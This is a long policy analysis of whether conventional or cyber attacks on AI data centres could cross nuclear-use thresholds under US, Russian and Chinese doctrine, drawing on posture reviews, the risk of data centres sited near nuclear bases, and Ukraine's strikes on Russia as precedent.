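The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gives a very different example of an extreme circumstance: "a near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states". This example does not depend on any particular attack. If the United States were fighting China over Taiwan and Russia in Europe, the circumstances would already be extreme before anyone bombed a data centre. Even a fairly small attack on AI infrastructure would then happen in conditions in which the government has said it might consider using nuclear weapons. The president would still need to think that a nuclear strike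 would defend a vital interest.

### AI as a declared vital interest

The posture reviews do not define vital interests, but Trump's *National Security Strategy* of November 2025 lists what the White House describes as core, vital national interests. One is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should lead the world. AI leadership therefore now falls under "vital interests", the term used in the nuclear formula.

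The overlap means less than it seems to. The list sets priorities for all of foreign policy, including trade and diplomacy, and the passage does not concern nuclear weapons. Other items are just as broad. One is a reasonably stable Western Hemisphere, yet nobody expects the United States to consider using nuclear weapons whenever a Latin American government becomes unstable. The AI item also concerns the spread of American technology abroad, which a foreign competitor could undermine without damaging any buildings.

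Whether AI counts as a vital interest makes almost no difference for an attack on American soil, because protecting the country from armed attack is a vital interest under any definition, whatever the target. The president would only have to argue that the attack had created extreme circumstances.

If China seemed about to build superintelligence, a president who accepted the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues might conclude that America's vital interests were in danger, even though nobody had attacked the United States. The US formula of "extreme circumstances" and "vital interests" does not limit nuclear weapons to retaliation, whereas Russia's five conditions each require an attack, a launch or some other hostile act. In the 2018 review, Pentagon officials claimed that every president since 1945 had considered nuclear use only "for defensive purposes". A preventive nuclear strike on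 Chinese data centres would be very hard to describe that way, and no official appears to have proposed one, but the declared policy does not clearly exclude it.

### What makes an attack strategic

"Strategic" could refer to the harm an attack does or to its effect on the balance of power, and for attacks on AI these can be very different. An attack meant to stop the United States from being first to superintelligence might change the balance of power for decades while killing only ten people and cutting off no one's electricity.

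John Rood, who was under secretary of defense for policy when the Pentagon published the 2018 review, gave the fullest official explanation. In the Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), he spoke of a non-nuclear attack that was "strategic in nature" and had "substantial impacts to our infrastructure, to our people". This suggests that the threshold depends on the harm an attack causes, so destroying an AI project might not qualify if the public barely noticed.

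But not all of the review's examples fit that reading. An attack on a warning radar might kill nobody, and it counts because of the capabilities the United States would lose. An administration that regarded its AI projects as decisive for national security could make a similar argument about data centres.

The comparison is imperfect because a country that loses its warning systems has more reason to act at once. It could lose much of its ability to respond to a nuclear attack within the hour, whereas a country that loses data centres would have months to rebuild them, move the work elsewhere or retaliate in other ways. The argument would be strongest if a rival was very close to superintelligence, because then the United States might not have those months.

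"Infrastructure" is the easiest of the four terms to apply. Data centres, chip plants and power stations are all infrastructure in ordinary English, and the text does not require the government to own them.

The federal government also keeps an official list of critical infrastructure sectors. The sixteen it confirmed in 2024 include energy, communications and information technology, but data centres do not have their own sector. Giving them one would make little difference to nuclear policy. The 2018 text refers to "infrastructure" in general and does not use the official list. It also covers infrastructure in allied and partner countries, where American designations do not apply. And since the list includes commercial facilities such as shopping centres and stadiums, a site's inclusion is little indication that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend it.

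The main limit is the word "significant". A bomb on any building in the United States would be an attack on infrastructure, so whether an attack crosses the threshold must depend mostly on the size of the loss.

### The 2018 dispute over cyberattacks

The closest precedent for debating a nuclear response to an attack on data centres is the argument over whether the United States would use nuclear weapons after a cyberattack. It began as soon as the 2018 review appeared. At the Pentagon's briefing, Michael Gordon of the *Wall Street Journal* told officials that readers understood the passage on infrastructure to cover a highly damaging cyberattack, and asked whether they had intended this.

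Rood replied that the government would consider the context of an attack and then choose a response, "perhaps to include nuclear weapons". Patrick Tucker of *Defense One* said that a National Academies study had found that a cyberattack on American infrastructure might, at worst, disrupt services for weeks, and he asked whether this would be extreme enough. Rood again declined to answer directly. He asked whether the attacker would also be using biological or chemical weapons, or attacking with conventional forces elsewhere.

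Rood and Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, insisted the policy was not new. Shanahan said the review "clarifies long-standing policy" and that the clarification made nuclear use less likely. Rood pointed out that the main sentence was identical to the one in Obama's review.

Officials were right that the main sentence had not changed, but the surrounding text had. The 2010 exceptions covered conventional, chemical and biological attacks, but not cyberattacks. The later text described attacks by their effects, so it could include cyberattacks, whether or not officials intended it to. Mount found that officials later contradicted one another, which suggests that they had not agreed on this.

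Perkovich argued that a nuclear response to a cyberattack would harm American interests, and the case for this view is strong. Russia and China are among the states most capable of crippling American infrastructure by hacking, and both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States would be risking nuclear war over a blackout from which it could recover. It might also misidentify the attacker, because hackers can route attacks through other people's computers. Other governments could adopt the same policy and threaten nuclear retaliation for the cyber operations that the United States carries out.

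The officials mainly replied that ambiguity strengthens deterrence, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the wording open. But foreign planners can also see that a nuclear response would be against American interests, and they will discount the threat. Colby made a similar point in 2026 when he complained that political leaders would probably refuse to use strategic nuclear weapons in a limited conflict.

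Perkovich is arguing about what a president should do, while Rood was defending what the text allows, so both could be right. The 2018 wording leaves room for a nuclear response to an extremely destructive cyberattack, as Wildeford and Delaney assume in their case against sabotage. But Rood's answers suggest that a cyberattack alone would be unlikely to justify one, since in his examples it mattered mostly as one part of a wider assault.

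Rood said that the American response would depend on context and would not be automatic even if Russia exploded a small nuclear weapon on the territory of a NATO ally. Context would also matter in any attack on AI infrastructure, since an attack on some data centres could hardly guarantee a nuclear response if the United States will not promise one to a nuclear attack.

### The promise to non-nuclear states

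The United States has also promised not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against states without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with their non-proliferation obligations. Read literally, this promise applies even when extreme circumstances threaten vital interests. If a covered country such as Brazil destroyed half of America's data centres, the circumstances might well be extreme, but the United States would have promised not to respond with nuclear weapons.

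The promise does not cover Russia, China or North Korea, because they have nuclear weapons. Russia and China are also the countries most able to carry out test strike 3 against the American mainland. The promise would matter more in a case of sabotage, or of strikes on American-owned data centres abroad, because many more countries could carry out such attacks.

The American pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states also depends on their compliance with non-proliferation obligations. The text does not specify who judges compliance, so in practice the American government would. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has no nuclear weapons, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations in June 2025. When Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026, Washington could therefore have argued that the pledge did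 not protect Iran, although the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons.

The American promise is firmer than Russia's in one respect, because it has no exception for a non-nuclear state that attacks together with a nuclear one. If Belarus attacked an American data centre with Russian help, the United States could, under its declared policy, consider using nuclear weapons against Russia but not against Belarus, provided Belarus had kept its non-proliferation obligations and controlled no nuclear weapons itself.

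The Pentagon has reserved the right to change the promise. In 2010 the only reason officials gave was the danger from biological weapons. In 2018 they widened the reason to "the evolution and proliferation of non-nuclear strategic attack technologies", which could easily include better cyberweapons. Countries covered by the promise remain protected until the United States adjusts it, though it could presumably do so during a crisis.

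### Test strikes 1 to 3

The table shows how the two most recent texts would apply to attacks on the United States itself, assuming that the attacker is Russia or China and that none of the sites serves nuclear forces.

| | 2018 wording | 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test strike 1: covert cyber sabotage of one AI site | Infrastructure, but hardly "significant" or "strategic" | Almost certainly outside |
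| Test strike 2: conventional strike on one remote data centre | Infrastructure, but probably not "significant" | Probably outside |
| Test strike 3: conventional strikes on several dozen sites | Fits | Probably fits |

Test strike 1 is much milder than the blackout that Rood would not classify. A company would lose a lot of money and time on one ruined training run, but the public might never hear of it. The site could conceivably hold the country's most advanced AI project, and officials might then call the sabotage strategic because of its effect on the balance of power. They would still have to prove who did it before they could justify even a conventional response.

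Test strike 2 would cause a far greater political crisis, because Russia or China would have openly attacked the American mainland. That would threaten a vital interest. But few people would die, and the lost compute would be a tiny share of the national total. Calling this a "significant strategic attack" would require a very loose reading of the term. The president would have many conventional ways to respond, including strikes on the attacker's own data centres.

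Test strike 3 fits the American wording more directly than Russia's or China's. Russia's condition on massive launches could cover it, depending on the weapons and the border they cross, while China's pledge excludes it. The United States has named attacks on infrastructure as an example, and the loss of 45 sites, with hundreds of deaths and perhaps long blackouts, would meet Rood's description of substantial harm. The 2022 phrase "high consequence, strategic-level attacks" is more restrictive, but it would be hard to argue that a coordinated bombardment of the country didn't meet it.

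It is much less likely that a president would act on this reading. The attacker would have nuclear weapons and could retaliate against American cities. In the 2018 review, the Pentagon also says that any nuclear operation would follow the law of armed conflict and minimize civilian damage. That would make it hard to justify a nuclear strike near a large population in response to destroyed computers. American conventional forces could impose comparable losses while keeping the nuclear threat in reserve.

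The risk would be higher if the attacks continued for months or came during a war that America was losing. The limited options that Colby wants could also affect the risk, since they are meant for a president who thinks conventional weapons are not enough and a strategic nuclear attack is too much.

### Compute in allied and partner countries

The American formula covers the vital interests of allies and partners as well as those of the United States, and the 2018 text expressly covers their infrastructure. The wording therefore extends to data centres in Britain, Japan or the Gulf. An American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates is Emirati infrastructure by location and could also be American infrastructure by ownership. The text does not specify whether location or ownership matters.

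The United States has formally promised nuclear protection to its treaty allies in Europe, Asia and the Pacific. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review also mentions partners in its formula, but it reserves the language of formal commitment for allies and does not list the partners. A threat to use nuclear weapons for a partner is therefore less credible than one for an ally, especially when the damage is limited to commercial property.

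Test strikes 1 and 2 would be weaker cases abroad than at home, because the harm would be the same but the attacker would not have touched American territory. Iran's strikes on three of Amazon's Gulf sites were already larger than test strike 2. Test strike 3 would fit the 2018 wording as well against an ally such as Japan as against the United States, but the president would be risking American cities over Japanese infrastructure. Allies have worried about this sort of choice since the Cold War.

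Taiwan is the hardest case. It is an American partner without a formal defence treaty, but destroying TSMC's chip plants there could do more harm to America's long-term supply of compute than bombing thirty American data centres. If AI leadership is a vital American interest, that interest is most exposed in Taiwan.

China may nonetheless care more about the outcome. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech to the National War College, Colby (2026) warned that an adversary fighting close to home might see the stakes as more immediate and more closely tied to its political survival than Americans do. His answer is mainly to make a Chinese attack fail. He testified that American forces' main task was to be able to defeat aggression along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Japan and Taiwan (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). He also said that American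 interests in the region were "not limitless".

An attack on TSMC's plants would probably come as part of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The United States would then have to decide whether to fight for the island, and the chips would be one of several reasons to do so. Under the declared policy, a president could consider nuclear weapons in that war even if China left the plants untouched, because the prospect of defeat would be the extreme circumstance and the policy does not rule out using nuclear weapons first.

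## When AI computing and nuclear forces share sites, networks or warning signals

Test strike 4 differs from test strike 3 only in entanglement, which means that nuclear and non-nuclear functions share sites, networks or equipment. An attacker aiming at AI chips could damage a rival's nuclear forces by mistake, or seem about to attack them.

An attack on a data centre could cross a nuclear threshold if the centre is beside a nuclear site, if nuclear forces depend on its work, or if the incoming missiles look like the start of a nuclear attack.

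### How a conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake

Inadvertent escalation occurs when conventional fighting leads to nuclear use that the attacker never meant to provoke. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) distinguishes it from deliberate use, which a government plans in order to win or to frighten an enemy, and from accidental use, such as one caused by a misunderstood order.

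Schneider, a Stanford researcher, draws on two earlier scholars of entanglement. James Acton argued in 2018 that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack sensors and communications that help the other fight conventionally. Some of these also serve nuclear forces, so one or both countries could lose much of their nuclear command and control as the war went on. Acton stressed that attacks on American systems could be as dangerous as American attacks on other countries' systems. Caitlin Talmadge found similar risks in a war between the United States and China, because the two countries have weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

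Acton and Talmadge wrote about military systems. Their argument applies to a data centre only if the centre supports such a system or is close enough to one that someone could confuse the two.

Jacquelyn Schneider adds that the danger depends on how a country arranges its networks. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can lose a lot of nodes and keep working. One that sends everything through a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but the loss of a single hub can cripple it. She expects a different danger from each arrangement:

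| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks entangled | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Safest, but slowest and most expensive |

Separate hubs create a risk of deliberate use because an attacker who is sure of disabling the whole nuclear network has a reason to strike first.

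For most of the nuclear age, the United States relied on a few satellites for missile warning, and they rarely did conventional work as well. Many sensors now serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so losing one matters less, but their data flow into a small number of processing centres. Moving the data to the cloud creates large databases that hold what Schneider calls "entire inventories of nuclear knowledge". She thinks attacks on these hubs are far more likely to cause inadvertent escalation than attacks on the sensors.

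Her conclusions about cyberattacks are hypotheses from network theory, which she does not test systematically against past crises. She doubts that hackers could disable a hub for long by cutting its electricity or cooling, since it should have generators or other backups. A missile that destroyed the building would do lasting damage, so her worry about hubs applies more strongly to test strike 4 than to hacking.

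### Data centres beside nuclear sites

Cheyenne, Wyoming, is the clearest case of a shared location. F.E. Warren Air Force Base, about five kilometres west of the city, is one of three American intercontinental missile bases and the headquarters for all three. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a company with Chinese origins was building a cryptocurrency mine about 1.6 kilometres from the base, next door to a Microsoft data centre that supported the Pentagon. The data centre was presumably about as close to the base. Microsoft warned the US government that the mine's location could help China gather intelligence.

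Meta is building a very large data centre in the same city, in south Cheyenne, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Why There's A Growing Opposition to Data Centers Across Rural America* (2026). WyoFile describes it as an AI data centre.

The missiles are further away. *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) describes a long drive from Cheyenne to even the nearest underground launch post. An accurate strike on a Cheyenne data centre would therefore be unlikely to damage a silo or the base. The danger is that officers watching the incoming missile could easily think it was aimed at the missile force's headquarters.

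The US government is offering land for data centres on an Alaskan base that has nuclear warning equipment. In February 2026 it asked companies whether they wanted land at three bases in the state for "large-scale commercial-use data center construction", according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*. One of the three, Clear Space Force Station, has radars that watch for missiles. In April the Air Force formally offered 12 parcels across the three bases, totalling about 4,700 acres, according to the department's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. The announcements do not give the distance between the land at Clear and the radars.

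These would be commercial projects. Under the lease terms that ClearanceJobs (2026) quotes, the government may buy computing from them but is "under no obligation to do so". Yet a local radio report in September, *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026), called them "new military data centers". If American journalists and officials describe the same buildings so differently, foreign planners could misjudge them too.

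Most of the other federal land on offer has a weaker link to nuclear forces. The Air Force has advertised space at five more bases, on leases of up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. The Army has conditionally agreed to data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to its *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. None of these seven sites is a base for intercontinental missiles. The Energy Department has chosen four of its own sites, including Idaho National Laboratory, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Federal land is being used to ‘power the global AI race’* (2025). That laboratory is known for research on nuclear energy, so an attack there would sound nuclear in a headline even though it would not hit any weapons.

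China could face the same problem if companies built large data centres near its silo field at Hami, in eastern Xinjiang.

### How far nuclear forces rely on AI and the cloud

The distance between a data centre and a radar does not show whether the radar depends on it, since a nearby centre may process none of the radar's data and the processing can be done thousands of kilometres away. Public statements contain much less information about this dependence than about location.

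General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work had yet to be done. He promised that a human would stay involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use.

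*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes this testimony and surveys related work. When the study appeared, Strategic Command had begun exploring AI, but the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use it at critical decision points in nuclear command. By 2021 the Missile Defense Agency had experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from cluttered data. The Air Force had been developing a cloud-based battle management system since at least 2022, but had not formally made it part of nuclear operations.

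Automated warning does not necessarily need a modern AI data centre. By the 1970s, American satellites were automatically distinguishing missile exhaust from background heat. Officials could truthfully say that nuclear warning uses AI even if all the computing was done in a small military facility that no attacker would count as part of the country's AI computing capacity.

Retired officers have made broader claims. In May 2026, David Deptula, a former Air Force general, argued that data infrastructure would be key to connecting American weapons, including missile defences (Fortune, 2026). John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, predicted that data would come "in mountains" to be processed in Colorado, where Denver had banned new data centres. The Washington Times (2026) linked his concern to Golden Dome, a missile shield that President Trump wants by 2028. Both men were defending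 data centres against public opposition, so they had reason to stress the centres' military importance. Their remarks are good evidence that missile defence will need more computing, but they do not show that commercial data centres now handle nuclear warnings.

The same caution applies to the Microsoft site in Cheyenne. Supporting the Pentagon could mean storing payroll records as easily as analysing intelligence.

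Governments have a good reason not to publish which data centres their nuclear forces use, because the list would help an enemy. But without the list, an attacker might strike what it believes is only an AI data centre, and the victim might see an attack on its nuclear warning system. The problem is probably worse in China, where outsiders cannot even establish how much AI computing there is.

### What a defender would see

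Missiles could cause a false nuclear alarm even if no data centre had any connection with nuclear forces. Hays describes roughly how the American warning system would handle a launch:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket, and radars track the missile.
2. Officials confer over secure links to assess the warning.
3. If the signs of an attack become firmer, another conference considers how to respond.
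4. If the president orders a nuclear strike, a final conference oversees sending the orders.

All this might have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, and within a few minutes for one fired from a submarine.

Satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust and radars measure its position and speed, but neither shows what kind of warhead it carries. If a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, both versions can have the same exhaust and follow the same path. Recognising the type of missile would rule out a nuclear warhead only if the defender was sure that the attacker had no nuclear version.

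The target is also uncertain. After a ballistic missile's engines stop, computers can project its path to the ground, and the predicted point of impact becomes more precise as tracking continues. Cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders can turn, which makes their targets harder to predict.

How precisely the defender needs to predict a missile's impact point depends on what surrounds the data centre. The missile field around F.E. Warren originally had 200 silos across about 21,000 square kilometres, or one for every 105 square kilometres. If an attacker fired at a data centre in the middle of such a field, and the defender could predict the impact only to within *r* kilometres, the circle of possible impact points would contain about π*r*² / 105 silos, assuming they were evenly spread. That is about 75 silos for an error of 50 kilometres and three for an error of 10 kilometres. The circle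 would contain fewer than one silo on average only if the error were below about 6 kilometres. These errors are illustrative because the accuracy of real warning systems is secret.

A raid on 45 inland sites would be more alarming than a single missile. If the attacker fired two missiles at each site, the defender might see 90 heading for places all over the country, probably timed to arrive together. A nuclear first strike would also be sudden and widespread. If hackers were attacking power stations at the same time, the defender might have to judge the raid while some of its communications were failing.

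The raid's small size could reassure China. Ninety missiles could not destroy its 320 new silos, let alone its submarines and mobile launchers, so an enemy trying to disarm it would probably send many more. But 90 would be more than enough to destroy command posts, radars and communications stations, which such an enemy would want to hit first. If a few missiles seemed to be heading for those places, China might expect a much larger attack to follow.

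Cruise missiles and drones fly low and do not produce the bright exhaust of a large rocket, so the defender might notice them late or not at all. This would leave less time for a false nuclear alarm to arise, but also less time to correct one.

### Backups and caution

A fatal mistake is less likely than the warning problem alone suggests, partly because nuclear command has backups. American commanders can send orders by satellite and several kinds of radio, and aircraft with long trailing antennas can reach submarines. The president can also command from the air. Losing one data centre, even one that processed warning data, should therefore not stop the United States from retaliating, and a president who knows this has less reason to launch in a hurry.

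Separate networks also help, because missile crews with their own cables would depend less on commercial networks. In June 2026, the Air Force began work in western Nebraska on corridors that will carry fibre-optic cables for its new Sentinel intercontinental missile (Kirkland, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program’s utility corridor project commences with ‘golden shovel’ groundbreaking event*).

Jacquelyn Schneider writes that people have so far been "overly cautious" about nuclear false alarms, especially those with a cyber cause. Hays cites a 1979 case in which a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and officials held a first conference but did not go on to the next. Research on real cyber operations, war games and surveys has found little evidence that cyberattacks make crises more violent.

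This is fairly strong evidence that test strike 1 would not lead to nuclear war, but weaker evidence about a missile raid. In 1979 officials could check other sensors and find that nobody had attacked. In test strike 4 the missiles would be real, so checking other sensors would confirm them, and officials would still be unsure about their warheads and targets. People under time pressure can also misjudge a real object on a radar screen. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft.

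Waiting would be the surest way to avoid a mistake, because the first explosions would show whether the warheads were nuclear. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and still retaliate. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would respond to a nuclear attack on warning, after the first explosions or once the whole attack was over. China's work on launching before enemy warheads land would let its leaders act sooner, but it would also create more opportunity for error.

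### Test strike 4 under the three doctrines

Whether test strike 4 meets a trigger depends mainly on whether it harms equipment that nuclear forces need or only lands near it.

| | Only an ordinary data centre beside a nuclear site is hit | The attack damages nuclear equipment, or a data centre on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: critical sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Does not fit | Fits if the loss would disrupt the response |
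| United States, 2018: attacks on nuclear forces, command or warning systems | Covered only as an attack on infrastructure | Fits directly |
| China: no first use | Excluded | Officially excluded, but within the disputed exception |

An attack can meet Russia's condition (c) whatever the attacker intended and however few sites it hit. If one of the 45 sites turned out to process data from early-warning radars, and Russia could not respond properly without it, an attack on that site alone would meet the condition. An attack on a power station that supplied both a data centre and a radar might also meet it, although a radar with good generators could keep working. Test strike 3 already met the condition on massive launches, so test strike 4 gives Russia a further ground for nuclear use. Hacking the site or releasing drones from inside Russia would not avoid condition (c), because it applies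 whatever weapon is used and whether or not the attack crosses Russia's border.

If a missile aimed at a leased data centre at Clear damaged the warning radar, it would count as an attack on a warning system under the 2018 American wording, whatever the attacker had meant to hit. It would also be more urgent than the loss of thirty ordinary data centres. The 2022 wording is less explicit, but an attack that caused a serious loss of missile warning would probably count as "strategic-level".

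For China, only test strike 4 could fall within the ambiguity Cunningham and Fravel described. If missiles meant for a data centre destroyed several silos, some Chinese strategists could argue that the enemy had in effect struck first. That argument would not apply if the missiles hit only the data centre, though China's leaders might still mistake the raid for a nuclear attack.

Even when test strike 4 fits a doctrine's wording, immediate nuclear use seems unlikely. The loss of one radar or a few silos would leave Russia, China or the United States with most of its nuclear forces, and conventional retaliation would be far less dangerous than a nuclear response. The greater risk may come in the following days. Jacquelyn Schneider warns that a government worried about its ability to retaliate may put more weapons on alert or let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch. A small malfunction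 or a second raid could then have much worse consequences.

### Separate sites and advance notice

As a remedy, Delaney recommends keeping data centres away from nuclear sites. Hendrycks and colleagues favour building them in remote areas, but governments put missile silos in those areas too, so following their advice could put data centres closer to the missiles.

In the United States, at least one very large data centre campus is planned in a state that hosts nuclear missiles. Time reports that 450 missiles and 45 command hubs are to be replaced across rural Wyoming, Nebraska, Colorado, Montana and North Dakota. Vogt and Kollars, at the Modern War Institute, list a planned 7.2-gigawatt campus in Montana. They do not say how far it would be from the nearest silo, and Montana is so large that the two may not conflict. They also mention a proposed nine-gigawatt power station for a campus in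 rural Utah, which is not one of the five missile states.

The objection is a good reason to set a minimum distance from nuclear equipment as well as from cities, rather than to build in cities. Tens of kilometres would probably be more useful than a few, given how many silos can lie within a modest tracking error. The Air Force already has to consider what stands near its missiles. Asked how the new silos might affect wind farms in Wyoming, an official named Kravitsky said his team would work with landowners on any encroachment, according to the News Letter Journal. In Alaska, the Air Force has promised to prefer data centre proposals that minimise risk to its missions. It could reasonably count an enemy attack on the data centre among those risks.

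Moving a data centre away from a nuclear warning radar would make an attack on it less dangerous, but perhaps more tempting. Some scholars whom Jacquelyn Schneider cites think that close ties between civilian and military systems can restrain attackers. A government might even want a data centre beside a radar, hoping that rivals would be too afraid of nuclear war to hit it. Still, relying on the radar for protection seems unwise. It works only if the attacker knows about the radar and cares about the risk, and if it fails, the country may lose its warning system as well as the data centre.

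Notifying the defender before impact could help prevent the mistakes that distance does not. Just after launch, the attacker could say that the missiles carried conventional warheads and name their targets, which the defender could compare with the missiles' paths. The attacker would give up little surprise, but the defender might not believe the message, since a country beginning a nuclear first strike would have strong reason to send the same one. The message would be more convincing if the raid was small and the attacker had no nuclear version of the missile.

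Governments could also tell one another in peacetime which areas to avoid. That would be fairly easy for silos and large radars, which satellites can already see. It would be much harder for a commercial data centre that secretly processed warning data, because naming it would reveal a valuable target. A government could avoid this problem by keeping nuclear work out of commercial AI data centres and announcing that it had done so, although its rivals could not easily check.

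## What happened when nuclear-armed states and their partners were attacked

Ukraine has attacked Russian territory many times since 2024, and some of the attacks met conditions in Russia's nuclear doctrine. Those that did are the best evidence of whether a government acts when its published conditions are met. There is less evidence for the United States, and it comes mainly from Iran's strikes on American-owned data centres in two partner countries in March 2026. Nobody has made a comparable attack on China, so its no-first-use pledge has not been tested in this way.

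### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but several nuclear powers arm it, so Russia's doctrine lets Moscow treat a Ukrainian attack as a joint attack with them. In July 2025 Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed that this provision still applied and called nuclear weapons an extreme measure for protecting Russia's sovereignty, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia warns nuclear doctrine applies to supported aggression, urges Ukraine negotiations* (2025).

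The attacks below came closest to meeting one of the five conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after any of them.

| Date | Attack | Condition arguably met | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir | (c) nuclear response, in the 2020 text | Continued the conventional war |
| August 2024 to spring 2025 | Ukrainian troops occupied part of the Kursk region | (d) conventional attack, once the 2024 text was in force | Retook the land with conventional forces |
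| From November 2024 | Western ballistic and cruise missiles hit targets in Russia | (a) missile warning, for the ballistic missiles | Fired a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro |
| June 2025 | Drones hit strategic bombers at their bases | (c) nuclear response | Heavy conventional raids |
| 2025 and 2026 | Hundreds of drones crossed the border in a single night | (e) massive launch | Continued the conventional war |

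The Armavir radar scans for nuclear missiles coming from the south, so its loss could plausibly have hindered a nuclear response. American officials told Kyiv privately that they were worried. But Russia has other radars and warning satellites, and could have argued either that the damage met the condition or that it did not.

The Kursk incursion tested both the 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's nuclear doctrine. When it began, the 2020 doctrine required a threat to the existence of the state, and the loss of a border district plainly did not amount to that. Ukrainian troops were still there in November 2024, when Putin approved the new test of a critical threat to territorial integrity. A foreign army holding Russian land clearly violates territorial integrity, yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons, even though it took until the following spring, and the help of North Korean soldiers,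 to drive the Ukrainians out. Its leaders evidently did not consider the loss critical, or did not think a nuclear strike was a sensible response.

On 19 November 2024, the day Putin approved the doctrine, Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles at an arsenal in the Bryansk region, and British Storm Shadow cruise missiles a day later. According to the Russian site Sibnet (2024), Peskov said such attacks could give Russia grounds for a nuclear response. On 21 November Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called the launch a response to the Western missiles. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Russia warned the United States about 30 minutes beforehand through a channel for reducing nuclear risks.

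Russia thus displayed a nuclear-capable weapon without carrying out a nuclear strike. The warning suggests that it took the danger of a misread launch seriously. PISM adds that Ukraine had long been firing Western missiles at occupied regions that Russia claims as its own. By Moscow's account, those were also attacks on Russian territory.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers came closest to Russia's nuclear forces, because some of the bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine released more than 100 small drones from trucks parked near several air bases, one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Keith Kellogg, then an American envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces greatly increased the risk of escalation.

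The condition on massive launches did not apply because the drones took off inside Russia. The condition on nuclear response is harder to dismiss, since bomber bases are military infrastructure that nuclear forces need. But the attack did not damage Russia's submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its long-range nuclear warheads, so Russia could still have retaliated on a huge scale. Ukraine also had an ordinary military reason for the attack, because the same bombers had been firing conventional missiles at its cities. The bombers' dual role is the kind of entanglement that Acton described, and the attack on them did not lead to nuclear use.

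The drone raids are the clearest case. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 318 drones over ten Russian regions and Crimea on the night of 26 November 2026, according to the Greek site Enikos (2026). By comparison, the version of test strike 3 described earlier would take about 90 missiles. In the ordinary sense of the word, 318 drones is a "massive" launch. On Trenin's broad reading of the condition, Putin has had ample grounds for a nuclear strike many times.

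The raids are only limited evidence about a missile attack. A long-range drone usually carries much less explosive than a cruise missile. Russian officers have also seen so many drones that they are unlikely to mistake another raid for the start of a nuclear war, but they have no such experience of 90 American missiles arriving at once.

### Chip plants, rubber and oil

Microelectronics plants are the closest match in Russia to AI infrastructure. In January 2025 drones hit Kremniy El in Bryansk, one of the country's largest makers of microelectronics and a supplier to its weapons industry. The company said it had suspended production. The attack damaged one factory, which makes it similar in scale to test strike 2, and it did not clearly meet any of the five conditions. Russia continued the conventional attacks it was already making.

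Attacks on plants like Kremniy El are a poor match for attacks on AI infrastructure in one important respect. These plants make components for the army, and nobody expected them to produce the chips for a superintelligence, so Russian leaders could regard the damage as a military setback without fearing that the country had lost its future.

Attacks on other industries come closer to the scale of test strike 3. By late October 2026 Ukraine had attacked at least six of Russia's dozen large rubber producers, according to The Insider's *Explosions heard near rocket fuel plant and Rosatom CHP plant*. Some of them make ingredients for solid rocket fuel. In November residents of Yefremov reported explosions near one of these plants and near the power station next to it, which Soviet planners originally built to supply the plant. Some homes lost heating. An attacker trying to stop work at a data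 centre would likewise have reason to attack both the building and its power supply.

The damage to oil refining is greater still. Malawi24's *Five Russian warplanes hit in Ukraine strike* (2026) cites a Reuters report that renewed drone attacks had cut Russian oil refining by about 45% since late October. The governor of the Samara region reported more than 145 drones in one night, one death and power cuts in several towns. Losing nearly half its refining must hurt Russia far more than losing its small stock of AI chips would. If those losses have not crossed Russia's nuclear threshold, the economic damage from destroying its data centres probably would not either.

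But Ukraine damaged the refineries over weeks, and Russia repaired some before Ukraine hit them again. Russian leaders had time between raids to see that the state was still working. Test strike 3 would do its damage within hours, perhaps before anyone knew how large the attack was.

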